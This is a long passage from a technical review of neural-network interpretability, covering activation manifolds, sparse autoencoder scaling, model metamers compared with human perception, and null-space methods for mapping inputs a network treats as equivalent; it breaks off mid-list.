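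The circle of months is easy to find at the word "August" but isn't detectable at the place and layer where the model adds. Counting months should be invariant to adding 12, since the ninth and the twenty-first month are both September. But the model still distinguishes 9 from 21 right after the addition, and treats them alike only in later layers. Anyone who assumed that the model calculates by moving around the circle would expect this invariance earlier than it appears.

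### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how a language model uses a manifold. It examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives only a sequence of tokens and can't see how much room is left, so it has to count the characters on the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit.

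The team found ten features that together cover the range of character counts, each active over part of it. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65. They also averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95% of their variance. A linear fit predicts the count from the activations with an R² of 0.985, so a researcher who ran only that fit could easily have concluded that the count lies along a single direction.

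#### How attention heads find the end of the line

The curve helps explain how the model compares the count with the line width. An attention head scores how well a vector from the current token matches vectors from earlier tokens, then copies information from the best matches. Here, the current token carries the character count i, and the previous newline carries the line width w. Certain heads rotate the count curve relative to the width curve, so each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

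A simplified version puts both numbers on a circle. If each character corresponds to an angle ω and the head's rotation corresponds to r characters, the match score is

cos(ω(w − i − r)).

The attention score peaks when exactly r characters remain in the line. Adding the same number to the position i and the line width w leaves the score unchanged, so being 40 characters into a 45-character line gives the same score as being 140 characters into a 145-character line. No single count feature could reveal this invariance, because it involves two quantities that change together. The real curves are less regular, but the heads still detect an approaching boundary at different line widths. If both numbers lay along straight lines, the score would be proportional to i × w, which has no peak near the end of the line.

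In the model, the cosine similarity between the vectors for counts and widths is at most about 0.25 before this transformation and nearly 1 after it. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different rotations to distinguish them. Later, it represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

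#### Causal tests

To check that the model uses this curve, the team removed the dimensions that contain it. Predictions became much worse when the next token was a newline and changed little otherwise. In a prompt that ended 42 characters into a line, they also replaced the count with the average activations for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether the model started a new line.

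Another test, similar to an optical illusion, inserted the symbols "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line's length. These symbols appear in files that record changes to computer code, and some counting heads attend to them. Inserting them drew these heads' attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the prediction. Of 180 character pairs, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code or delimiters.

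#### Why the team needed both descriptions

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the mechanism without features, by training classifiers on the activations and intervening on them, but they made little progress. They had not realised that the model represents the count and the line width separately, or that it represents the width only at newlines. The features showed them what to look for and where.

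The features were not enough by themselves. Dozens of them seemed vaguely related to newlines, and their separate roles became clear only when the team tested them on artificial text with known line widths. Even then, explaining the comparison feature by feature requires a long list of interactions between count features and width features, a burden the team calls a "complexity tax". The geometric account replaces that list with a rotation. But the geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and works best for a quantity they already know how to measure. For the parts of the task that depend on the meaning of the next word, the team relied on features alone.

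Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a related curve in another model, a helix for character counts in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the helix's three main dimensions sharply increased line-breaking errors. They then trained the model to bring its activations closer to a perfect helix, without training it on the correct output, and the average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. But copying only the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error to 12.9. Most of the benefit must have come from changes outside the helix, so even a manifold that passes causal tests can be a small part of what determines the behaviour.

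### Why a wider dictionary may keep cutting the same curve

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) explains why a larger dictionary might divide familiar manifolds into smaller pieces instead of describing more concepts.

Many SAEs are trained with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, which encourages them to use few features. On a circle of radius 1, a point that lies along a feature's direction needs a coefficient of 1. A point halfway between two neighbouring features needs both, with coefficients that add up to 1/cos(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the features. This sum is 1.41 with four evenly spaced features, 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24. Adding features therefore keeps reducing the penalty, but by less and less. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a circle, the loss kept falling until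 there were dozens of features.

Each feature used for the circle can't be used for a rarer concept. In their model of this competition, the i-th most common concept occurs with probability proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n features is proportional to n^−β. If β is greater than α, extra features on a manifold soon bring little benefit, and the number of concepts the SAE finds grows in proportion to its size. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts found per feature falls towards zero as the dictionary grows. In their simulation of one very common manifold and many simple concepts that need only one feature each, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

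Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. When they trained SAEs on points on the surface of spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, below their rough estimates of α (0.07 to 0.7), which suggests the problem could occur. But in what they consider the more realistic case, the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as activations do when a concept is present to different degrees. There, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra features after about two per dimension. Michaud and colleagues also found few nearly parallel features in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which is weak evidence against very fine tiling.

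Bhalla and colleagues saw dilution in Llama, which suggests that real SAEs often use more features than they need. It doesn't suggest that the surplus grows without limit. If tiles do get narrower, that could be another reason features in larger dictionaries respond less reliably to similar texts.

### A separate feature for every orientation

Symmetries can also split a concept across several features. Unless the network is invariant to rotation, the four quarter-turn rotations of a cup image produce different activations, and an ordinary SAE may need four features for "cup", one for each orientation. Examining one of these features alone would not reveal that the other three represent the same object.

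Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, adapt the linear representation hypothesis to this situation:

Φ(g·x) = Σ cᵢ(x) ρ(g)dᵢ.

Rotating the image leaves the coefficients cᵢ unchanged, while the matrix ρ(g) transforms the directions. The SAE learns coefficients that stay nearly the same across an orbit. A separately fitted matrix M predicts how a quarter-turn changes the network's activations. Applying M twice predicts the effect of a half-turn, and a second matrix does the same for reflections.

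Erdogan and Lucic first tested the method on artificial 16-dimensional data with known features. The equivariant SAEs recovered these features more accurately than ordinary SAEs and were better at detecting when each was active, especially when there were more features than dimensions, but they reconstructed the data less accurately. Erdogan and Lucic suspect that ordinary SAEs learn directions that help reconstruct many different inputs but match none of the true features.

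The experiments also used images of simple shapes, galaxies and blood cells. Classifiers trained on the equivariant SAEs' outputs generally identified what was in the images better than classifiers trained on the outputs of other SAEs, and for galaxies they did as well as classifiers that used the network's own activations. How well an SAE reconstructed activations was again a poor guide to how well classifiers did with its outputs. The equivariant SAEs reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs of the same size for two small networks, but tended to do worse for the three larger ones.

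The fitted matrices provide more direct evidence about the networks. This table shows the R² for predicting activations after a quarter-turn, using M or simply assuming that nothing changes:

| Network | Using M | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, shapes | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Small fully connected network, shapes | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Vision transformer, shapes | 0.98 | 0.95 |
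| Galaxy network | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Blood-cell network | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The small convolutional network is far from invariant, but training made the features of its equivariant SAE nearly invariant. The information about rotation is in M, so these features are not evidence that the network is insensitive to rotation.

The method has been tested only on small discrete groups: quarter-turns and reflections for images, and cycles of up to 32 steps for the artificial data. Erdogan and Lucic leave larger and continuous groups to future work. The analyst also has to choose the group beforehand, and a single matrix may not describe every transformation well.

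### Is the geometry still there in all the features together?

Bhalla and colleagues defend SAEs by arguing that if an SAE reconstructs activations well, its features must jointly preserve the geometry, however fragmented they look individually.

If every reconstruction is within ε of the original activation vector, then two inputs with the same coefficients for all features have activations at most 2ε apart, because they share a reconstruction. Conversely, two inputs with identical activations have identical coefficients, because the encoder receives only the activations. The full list of coefficients therefore determines which inputs share a representation, within a tolerance of 2ε. On this view, a concept's structure is missed because the features are read one at a time.

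Comparisons between SAEs support this defence. Bhalla and colleagues found that different SAEs learned quite different individual features, but their joint responses to points on the same manifold were closely aligned. The SAEs seem to divide the same manifold in different places. This might also explain why strengthening a single feature often steers a model unreliably, since it pushes the activations in a straight line off the curved manifold.

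The defence is convincing about what information the features contain, but less convincing about whether they explain it. The network's raw activations also contain all of the geometry, and researchers train SAEs because raw activations are so hard to interpret. If an analyst has to regroup thousands of features before a circle appears, SAEs lose much of their advantage over raw activations.

The guarantee also requires ε to be small for every input, but researchers usually report an average. Most of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues analysed left between 11% and 15% of the variance unexplained. Two inputs with the same coefficients could still differ in the unexplained part, and later layers might use that difference.

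## Do networks and people treat the same inputs as equivalent?

Features and heatmaps describe how a network responds to inputs we already have. A more direct way to study an equivalence class is to construct new members of it. For example, we can start with a photograph of a cup, search for another image that produces the same activations, and show that image to people. If they also see a cup, they treat the two images as equivalent, as the network does, but if they see only noise, the network is invariant to a difference that is obvious to people.

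Researchers call such an image a model metamer. The term comes from the study of colour vision, where a mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light because both affect the eye's colour receptors in the same way. Feather, Durango, Gonzalez and McDermott applied the idea to neural networks in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019). In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested metamers from a wide range of networks on several hundred people.

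### Making a metamer

Let Φₖ(x) be the activations at layer k for a photograph x. The 2023 procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a layer k and record A = Φₖ(x).
2. Start from an image x′ of faint random noise on a grey background.
3. Calculate the mismatch, ‖A − Φₖ(x′)‖ / ‖A‖.
4. Adjust all the pixels slightly to reduce the mismatch, much as feature visualisation does to increase an activation, and repeat from step 3, for 24,000 adjustments in total.

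The search adjusts an image's pixels, or a sound's waveform, while the network's weights stay fixed. It does not reward an image for looking unlike a cup, whereas Jacobsen and colleagues deliberately gave a picture of one thing the logits of another.

If two inputs produce the same activations at layer k, they also produce the same activations at every later layer and the same predicted label, because each layer computes its activations from those before it. Formally, if Φₖ₊₁(x) = h(Φₖ(x)) and Φₖ(x′) = Φₖ(x), then Φₖ₊₁(x′) = Φₖ₊₁(x). The activations at earlier layers can still differ, so an equivalence class can grow from one layer to the next but never shrink. In some networks, including ResNet50, connections that skip layers could carry unmatched information past layer k, so Feather and colleagues matched activations only where all the routes come together.

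In practice the match is never exact, and later layers could magnify a small mismatch. Feather and colleagues therefore kept a metamer only if it passed two checks. First, its activations had to match the original's more closely, on three measures of similarity, than a baseline computed from a million random pairs of training examples. The baseline was necessary because even unrelated photographs can have fairly similar activations at some layers. Second, the network had to give the metamer and the original the same label. For 209 of the 219 vision layers, the final activations of metamers and originals had an average rank correlation above 0.99.

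### What people saw and heard

The vision experiments used 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and keyboard. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or a metamer, so nobody could recognise a metamer from memory of its original. The analysis included 270 people across 12 experiments.

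In the hearing experiments, 120 people listened to two-second clips of speech and identified the middle word from a list of 793. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time for images and 0.1% for words.

This test is lenient because participants only had to put a metamer in the same category as the original, even if they could tell the two apart. Feather and colleagues chose this standard because people can use any visible difference to distinguish two images, while most of the networks had learned a single task. A network could share all the invariances that people use to recognise objects and still fail a test of indistinguishability.

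The first five vision networks included AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet50. Five others had trained on larger datasets, including two versions of CLIP and a large vision transformer. For all ten, people recognised metamers from early layers well, but their accuracy fell for later layers and was close to chance by the last. The networks still classified these metamers as accurately as the original photographs. Many of the late-layer metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern, such as consistently mistaking cats for dogs.

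For both hearing networks, people's recognition of the metamers also fell sharply, and those from late layers sounded like noise. An older, hand-designed model of hearing shows how this can happen. It passes sound through a bank of filters and then averages each filter's power over time. People could understand metamers that matched the filter outputs before averaging, but not those that matched only the averages, because averaging over time removes the order of the sounds, which speech depends on.

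### Different ways of training

The decline does not seem to depend on learning from labels, which rewards a network only for naming objects and so does little to preserve other information. Feather and colleagues found much the same decline in four networks trained without labels. Their training rewards similar activations for different crops of the same photograph and, in most cases, different activations for different photographs. Some of these networks had more recognisable metamers at middle layers, but recognition still approached chance at the final layers.

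Networks also tend to rely on texture more than people do. Training on photographs repainted in the styles of various artworks reduces this tendency, but it did not make metamers easier to recognise.

Adversarial training helped much more. Metamers from all the adversarially trained vision networks were easier to recognise than those from standard networks. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this benefit. In the hearing networks, adversarial training worked better when the perturbations altered a cochleagram, a picture of the sound's energy at each frequency over time, than when they altered the raw waveform.

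Even so, for every network tested, people recognised late-layer metamers less well than natural images or sounds. The vision results probably make the networks seem closer to human perception than they are, because someone choosing from 16 categories can often guess correctly from a badly distorted picture. Average recognition rates also hide large differences between images. For an adversarially trained AlexNet, people agreed on which final-layer metamers they could recognise and which they couldn't.

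### Invariances that other networks do not share

If recognising cups required a network to treat a certain patch of noise as a cup, other accurate networks should treat it as one too. Feather and colleagues tested this by showing each network's metamers to all the others. The other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet50, which suggests that many of its invariances are idiosyncratic, products of its particular architecture and training rather than the task.

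Feather and colleagues also found that how well people recognised the metamers from each layer correlated with how well other networks did, at 0.86 for vision and 0.94 for hearing. Some of this agreement is expected, because metamers from early layers closely resemble the originals and both people and networks can recognise them. Adversarial training made metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise, so it seems to remove some idiosyncratic invariances. If it had replaced them with new idiosyncratic ones, other networks would still have recognised the metamers poorly.

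Many different functions can fit the same training data, so two image classifiers can agree on photographs and disagree about noise. Idiosyncratic invariances are therefore expected. People might have some of their own, in which case the experiments would show something common to all recognition systems rather than a difference between networks and people. Nobody can yet rule this out by running the same search on a brain, because the search requires access to the brain's internal responses. *MAME* (2025) instead uses people's responses to guide the search for human metamers. Feather and colleagues mainly reply that changes to training and architecture greatly reduced networks' idiosyncratic invariances, so a recognition system doesn't have to have so many.

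### Why robustness and brain predictions miss the problem

Robustness tests detect sensitivity errors, while the metamer test detects excess invariance, so a network can pass one and fail the other. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and the recognisability of final-layer metamers had a correlation of 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

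Two variants of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people found metamers from one much easier to recognise. That network blurs its activations slightly before discarding some of them, which prevents fine patterns from being mistaken for coarse ones. The other begins with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex. The blurring network's advantage was mostly in its middle layers, with little improvement at the end.

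Measures of similarity to the brain were no better at predicting how well people recognized a network's metamers. A common measure is how accurately a weighted sum of the network's activations predicts recorded brain responses. For four visual areas in monkeys, the correlations between these prediction scores and metamer recognition were 0.10, 0.13, 0.40 and 0.45, none significant after correction for multiple tests. For human auditory cortex as a whole, the correlation was −0.06.

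A network can predict brain responses well and still fail the metamer test because its prediction score depends on which inputs are tested. A photograph and its metamer have the same activations at the matched layer, so any prediction from that layer must be the same for both. A difference in the brain's responses to the two would lower the score only if the test images included metamers.

Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) show in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* that fitting networks to the same brain data does not give them the same invariances. They used 80 vision networks from 15 architecture families to predict brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. They then made 9,000 images, each designed to leave one family's predictions unchanged, and measured how much every family's predictions changed. On the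 scale they used, 0 means no change and 1 is the average squared difference between predictions for two unrelated photographs. The average change was 0.087 within the family used to make the image and 0.413 in other families.

The method partly guarantees the low score within a family, but not the high score across families. Transfer can also be one-way. If family B is invariant to everything that family A is invariant to, and more, A's metamers will transfer to B, but many of B's will not transfer to A. STIR, a measure of shared invariance, is directional for the same reason. Ono and colleagues found that most of this imbalance came from general tendencies of each family rather than particular pairings.

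### One metamer is a sample from a large set

The main objection to this method is that a search finds one member of an enormous equivalence class. The result can depend on where the search starts, how it adjusts the image and whether it favours natural-looking pictures.

The circle function x² + y² shows how much a small change to the search objective can change which metamer the search finds. A plain search for a metamer of (1, 0) that starts from (0.3, 0.4) moves straight outwards and stops at (0.6, 0.8). Adding a small penalty on the size of y makes it end near (1, 0), while adding a small reward for distance from (1, 0) instead makes it end near (−1, 0), on the opposite side of the circle.

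Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, studied the same choice for images. Their searches minimise

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ / ‖Φ(x)‖ + λR(x′),

where the regulariser R expresses a preference among images and λ sets its strength. They compared three options:

- **No regulariser:** R is zero, as in the main experiments by Feather and colleagues.
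- **A human-leaning regulariser:** R penalises sharp, noisy detail, which makes the result look more like a natural image.
- **An adversarial regulariser:** R rewards images that look different from the original according to LPIPS, the learned measure of visual similarity.

Without a regulariser, people's judgements differed greatly between standard and adversarially trained networks. In one test, participants decided whether a metamer looked more like the original photograph or the noise from which the search had started. In another, they matched metamers to three possible originals, where guessing would be right a third of the time. The results for ImageNet networks were:

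| Network | Training | Looked more like the original than the noise | Matched to the right original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Standard | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| ResNet18 | Adversarial | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| ResNet50 | Standard | 5.3% | 38.4% |
| ResNet50 | Adversarial | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| VGG16 | Standard | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| VGG16 | Adversarial | 95.5% | 91.8% |

The near-perfect scores are consistent with Feather and colleagues' finding that metamers from adversarially trained networks were less than fully recognisable. Naming what a picture shows without seeing the original is harder than judging whether it looks more like a particular dog or like noise, or matching it to one of three photographs.

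The results depended heavily on the regulariser. With the human-leaning regulariser, metamers from a standard ResNet50 had some of the original image's colours. With the adversarial regulariser, even an adversarially trained ResNet50 produced metamers that looked nothing like the original, and Nanda and colleagues report that every network appeared to share almost no invariance with people. The choice of random starting image made no significant difference.

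A recognisable metamer is weak evidence that a network groups inputs as people do if the search favoured natural images. The original photograph belongs to its own equivalence class, so a search with a strong enough preference for natural images could find a recognisable metamer for any network. Stretch-and-Squeeze has a similar bias because it searches only among the outputs of an image generator. A single unrecognisable metamer is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the class contains an image people would not group with the original. Search bias therefore does not undermine the basic finding that networks and people group inputs differently.

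Uneven sampling is a more serious problem for comparisons between networks. Nanda and colleagues recommend searching without a regulariser for these comparisons, but such a search still doesn't evenly sample the inputs a network treats as equivalent. Adversarial training might make the recognisable inputs easier to reach from noise without removing many of the unrecognisable ones. The results with the adversarial regulariser are compatible with this possibility, because they show that unrecognisable inputs remain but not how common they are.

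Feather and colleagues tested whether favouring smooth images was enough by itself to make a network's metamers recognisable to people. It made metamers from a standard AlexNet easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did. It also made activations harder to match. With the strongest smoothness setting, only two of 400 first-layer metamers passed the checks.

Nanda and colleagues also compared many combinations of architecture and training, using LPIPS in place of survey participants. The networks with the most human-like invariances had skip connections and were trained without labels and against adversarial perturbations. LPIPS ranked networks much as people did but often gave them lower scores. For example, the adversarially trained ResNet50 scored 54% with LPIPS on the first test and 99.5% with people. The LPIPS rankings are therefore more reliable than the size of the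 differences between its scores.

### Does recognition require an invariant representation?

A network that copied its input would pass the metamer test, because every metamer would be identical to its original, but it would be useless for recognising anything. Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a network to share people's invariances.

Failing the metamer test doesn't show that a model's representation is absent from the brain. There is considerable evidence that people use time-averaged statistics when they listen to sounds, but speech metamers that match only those averages are unintelligible. The brain presumably keeps other information too.

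Feather and colleagues suggest that the brain may preserve differences that these networks discard. It could represent an object's identity and orientation along separate directions in its representation. A later stage could then use only the identity information, so recognition would be invariant to orientation even though the representation was not. If so, networks may need to preserve more information to become more human-like, perhaps through training on several tasks at once.

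### Have newer vision models narrowed the gap?

Larger training datasets had not closed the gap by 2023, since the CLIP networks and the large vision transformer failed in much the same way as older networks. Later work has extended the method but offers little direct evidence on whether newer vision models agree better with people. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), for example, applies it to networks that process graphs.

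Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, found that late-layer metamers of single networks were still unrecognisable. They then searched for images that matched the original image's activations in several networks at once, making ten adjustments for one network before moving on to the next. All the networks must treat such an image as equivalent to the original, so it should not differ from the original in ways that only one network ignores.

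This worked well for groups of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. Their late-layer metamers were recognisable whether or not the networks were adversarially trained. Groups of ordinary vision transformers produced images that were neither natural-looking nor easy to recognise. Groups of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified, so an image can look natural without preserving the object's identity.

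These results support the view that many inhuman invariances are specific to individual networks, but they don't show that any individual network has improved. Lukas and colleagues also used other networks and automatic image measures to evaluate the images. Networks predicted human recognition well in the 2023 experiments, but those experiments used metamers of single networks, and the predictions may be less accurate for images optimized for several networks at once.

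The 15 families that Ono and colleagues studied include fairly recent designs, such as ConvNeXt, Swin and MaxViT. The transfer scores show that these families still differ in what they ignore, but don't show which is closest to people. Repeating the 16-category test with current vision models would provide much better evidence on that question.

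## Can the whole set of equivalent inputs be mapped?

A metamer is only one member of an equivalence class. To know everything a network ignores about a photograph of a cup, we would need a description of the whole class. Researchers have tried three approaches, each of which leaves something out:

| Approach | What it describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Null space of the last layer | All activation vectors that give the same class scores | Which of these vectors real inputs can produce, and what earlier layers ignore |
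| Paths along null directions | A connected set of inputs around a starting point | Separate pieces of the class |
| Generative inversion | A varied sample of natural-looking inputs | Inputs unlike the generator's training data |

### The null space of the last layer

The last layer of most classifiers multiplies a vector of activations f by a matrix W to get a score for each class. Adding a vector v from the null space of W leaves the scores unchanged, because Wv = 0. For example, suppose W has the rows (1, 0, 1) for "cup" and (0, 1, 1) for "bowl". The activations f = (4, 1, 2) then score 4 + 2 = 6 for cup and 1 + 2 = 3 for bowl. The vector (1, 1, −1) is in the null space because both rows give 1 − 1 = 0. Adding it to f gives (5, 2, 1), which also scores 6 and 3. The line through f in this direction contains every activation vector with those two scores, so the whole set of equivalent inputs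 to this one layer can be mapped exactly.

In a real layer, analysts find the null space by singular value decomposition. This gives a set of perpendicular directions in activation space, ordered by how much a step of length 1 in each direction changes the scores. The directions with no effect span the null space. If they form the columns of a matrix Vₙ, the null part of f is VₙVₙᵀf, and subtracting it gives

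f̃ = f − VₙVₙᵀf.

In the example, the null part of f is (1, 1, −1), so f̃ = (3, 0, 3), which again scores 6 and 3.

#### Giving the null part a meaning

A list of ResNet50's 1,048 or more null directions would mean little to anyone. The method of Yadid and colleagues, called SING, therefore fits a linear map T that predicts CLIP's vector for an image from the classifier's activations. More complex translators did only slightly better. SING then computes two angles:

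- The **image score** is the angle between T(f) and T(f̃). It measures how much removing the null part changes the image's overall content.
- The **attribute score** is the angle between T(f) and CLIP's vector for a phrase such as "an image of a cup", minus the angle between T(f̃) and that vector. It measures how much closer to the phrase the removal brings the image.

In one illustrated example, image scores below about 10° and attribute scores below about 3° corresponded to barely visible changes.

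Ideally, a classifier would have high image scores and attribute scores near zero for the correct class, so that the background of a cup image could change freely but the image would still show a cup. Yadid and colleagues compared five networks, using 10,000 activation vectors from each. DinoViT had the highest ratio of image score to attribute score, and ResNeXt101 had the lowest. For individual classes, DinoViT's attribute scores were typically below 1° in magnitude. ResNet50's were larger and varied more, and porcupines and sports cars were among the classes that lost the most meaning.

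They also looked for the most damaging null directions. Starting from sports cars, they moved the activations towards the phrase "an image of a jellyfish" without leaving the null space, until the image score reached 40°. The class scores stayed the same, but the angle to the jellyfish phrase changed by these amounts:

| Network | Change in angle to "jellyfish" |
|---|---|
| DinoViT | 5.0° |
| BiT-ResNet | 9.2° |
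| ResNeXt101 | 11.2° |
| ResNet50 | 12.0° |
| EfficientNet | 12.4° |

Part of DinoViT's advantage may come from the dimensions of its last layer. The layer receives 1,024 activations and produces 1,000 scores, so it may have as few as 24 null directions. This gives DinoViT far fewer ways to steer towards a jellyfish than ResNet50 has, regardless of how well each network learned its task. Fixing the image score at 40° makes the steps comparable in size but does not correct for the difference in null directions.

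#### From activations back to images

SING covers only the last layer. Anything that earlier layers discard is already missing from f, and the metamer experiments suggest that they discard a lot.

f̃ may also not be the activation vector of any image. ResNet50's final activations cannot be negative, because they are averages of non-negative numbers. If the same were true in the cup example, (2, −1, 4) would have the right scores but no input could produce it. The null space can therefore make the set of equivalent inputs look larger than it is. Yadid and colleagues generate images from the translated vectors but treat these images only as illustrations.

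The scores also depend on how CLIP measures similarity. Replacing CLIP with EVA02, another image-text model, left the ranking of the five networks unchanged, so the ranking is probably not specific to CLIP. But the translator also has a null space, because CLIP's vectors have fewer dimensions than ResNet50's. If a difference between two images falls in both null spaces, SING gives it a score of zero. In one check on the translator, the accuracies of classifiers trained on activations before and after translation had a correlation of 0.972 across networks. However, this check used only the part of the activations that affects the class scores, and SING's conclusions are about the other part.

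### Following null directions through the whole network

To follow a network's null directions as they change from one input to the next, Benfenati and Marta use the pullback metric, which translates distances between outputs into a measure of distance between inputs. With ordinary distance on the outputs, it is the matrix

g(x) = J(x)ᵀJ(x),

where J(x) is the Jacobian. For a small step v, the output moves by a squared distance of about vᵀg(x)v = ‖J(x)v‖². The null directions are the eigenvectors of g(x) with eigenvalue 0.

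For the circle function x² + y², the Jacobian is (2x, 2y), and g has the rows (4x², 4xy) and (4xy, 4y²). Multiplying g by (−y, x) gives zero, so (−y, x) is the null direction. At (1, 0) it points straight up. If we take small steps in the null direction and recompute it after each one, we move around the circle.

*A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* turns this idea into an algorithm called SiMEC:

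1. Compute g at the current input.
2. Find an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.
3. Reverse it if it points backwards compared with the previous step. Both v and −v are valid eigenvectors, and software may return either, so without this check the path could turn around and retrace itself.
4. Move a short distance δ in that direction and repeat.

A companion algorithm, SiMExp, follows the other eigenvectors to move between equivalence classes. Alternating the two algorithms can map the inputs that produce a range of outputs, such as those around x for which a classifier's probability is between 0.90 and 0.94.

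#### What the theorems guarantee

Benfenati and Marta's theorems assume smooth activation functions and full-rank weight matrices. Under these conditions, the output stays constant along a smooth path if and only if the path follows null directions. Each connected class of equivalent inputs is a smooth surface, and all classes have the same dimension.

These guarantees apply only to the piece of the class that contains the starting point. Benfenati and Marta illustrate this with the Ackley function, a bumpy surface often used to test optimisation methods. Four separate curves on it have the same height, and following one never leads to the other three. More precise derivatives would not help, because another function could match the Ackley function everywhere near the curve being followed and have no other points at that height. To find the other pieces, an analyst needs a starting point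 on each, which a metamer search from several images might provide.

Many networks also violate the smoothness assumption because they use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Benfenati and Marta (2024), in *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III*, extend the method to such networks, where classes can differ in dimension. For example, the function max(0, 3x) on three-dimensional space is constant on each plane where x has a fixed positive value, but zero throughout the half-space where x is negative. A path could accidentally cross from one kind of class to the other, so a modified version of SiMEC stops when g changes abruptly.

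This precaution can end a path too early. A small ReLU network can compute |x| + |y| exactly, and this function equals 1 on a diamond. The diamond is connected, but g jumps at every corner, so the modified algorithm would trace only one of its four sides.

#### Drift and coverage

Straight steps gradually leave a curved class. On the circle function, a step of 0.1 from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) raises the output from 1 to 1.01. Each further step adds 0.01, so the path spirals outwards and the output reaches about 1.73 after one lap. With steps of 0.01, it reaches only about 1.06, but a lap takes roughly 640 steps instead of 73. Rounding errors add to the problem because software may return a tiny positive or negative eigenvalue instead of zero. SiMEC tracks how far the output has moved but does not correct the path.

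A path can also leave the range of meaningful inputs, for instance by giving a pixel a brightness of 257 when the maximum is 255. The analyst can stop there or move the input back to the nearest permitted value. Moving it back can badly distort the path, because the nearest permitted input may not be in the same class.

Covering a whole equivalence class is harder for images. Benfenati and Marta count 774 dimensions in each equivalence class of a network that sorts 784-pixel images into ten digits (or 775, since the ten probabilities must add up to 1). They calculate that ten rounds of building a grid along all the null directions would produce about 10²³²⁹ images, so they choose a random null direction at each step instead. They took 1,000 steps from a 0 and from a 5, and the network gave the resulting images the same probabilities as the originals, 99.78% for the 0 and 99.64% for the 5.

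The experiment confirms that moving along null directions preserves the output, but it explores very little of the class. A random walk of 1,000 steps typically ends about 32 step lengths from where it began, because most steps point in unrelated directions. Benfenati and Marta estimate that the chance of returning to the same image is about 0.06%, but this figure reflects the size of the class rather than how well the walk covers it.

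The method is more promising when there are few inputs. Benfenati and Marta also trained a network to predict a power plant's electrical output from air temperature, exhaust vacuum, air pressure and humidity. With four inputs and one output, each class of equivalent inputs has three dimensions. Starting from a day at 23.64 °C, their walk found other combinations of conditions for which the network predicted the same 469.69 megawatts. An engineer could plausibly map most of this class and check whether it makes physical sense.

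#### Transformers and inputs that match no real token

*Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) applies SiMEC to a small vision transformer for handwritten digits and to versions of BERT, an older language model, that detect hate speech or fill in missing words. A transformer converts each word fragment or image patch into a vector called an embedding. SiMEC changes these embeddings, and the analyst can choose which ones to hold fixed.

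The time per step grows with the cube of the number of embedding values. Running 1,000 steps took 339 seconds per image on average for the vision transformer and nearly two hours per sentence for BERT.

BERT has a fixed vocabulary, so nearly every point along a path falls between the embeddings of real tokens. To turn these points into text, Benfenati and colleagues first limited the embeddings to the range found in real data. They then used BERT's word-prediction layers to suggest five replacements for each altered token. In a test on eight sentences, some of the texts received a different label from the original, although SiMEC is supposed to keep the output constant. On average, the original label still had a higher probability than with SiMExp, which is designed to change the class.

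These failures are consistent with the theorems, which apply to exact paths through embedding space, not to sentences decoded from those paths. The step size may also have contributed. By default, SiMEC uses a step of 1 divided by the square root of the largest eigenvalue of g. This formula accounts for how steep the function is but not for how sharply its equivalence classes bend. On the circle function at (1, 0), it gives a step of 0.5, which raises the output from 1 to 1.25.

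### Sampling what a representation discards

A third approach gives up on tracing the class and learns to draw examples from it. Rombach and colleagues start from a photograph's representation and generate other images that could have produced it. Their method has three parts:

1. An autoencoder compresses each image x into a shorter vector u = E(x), from which a decoder D can reconstruct the image. This vector should preserve nearly everything in the image, including what the network under study ignores.
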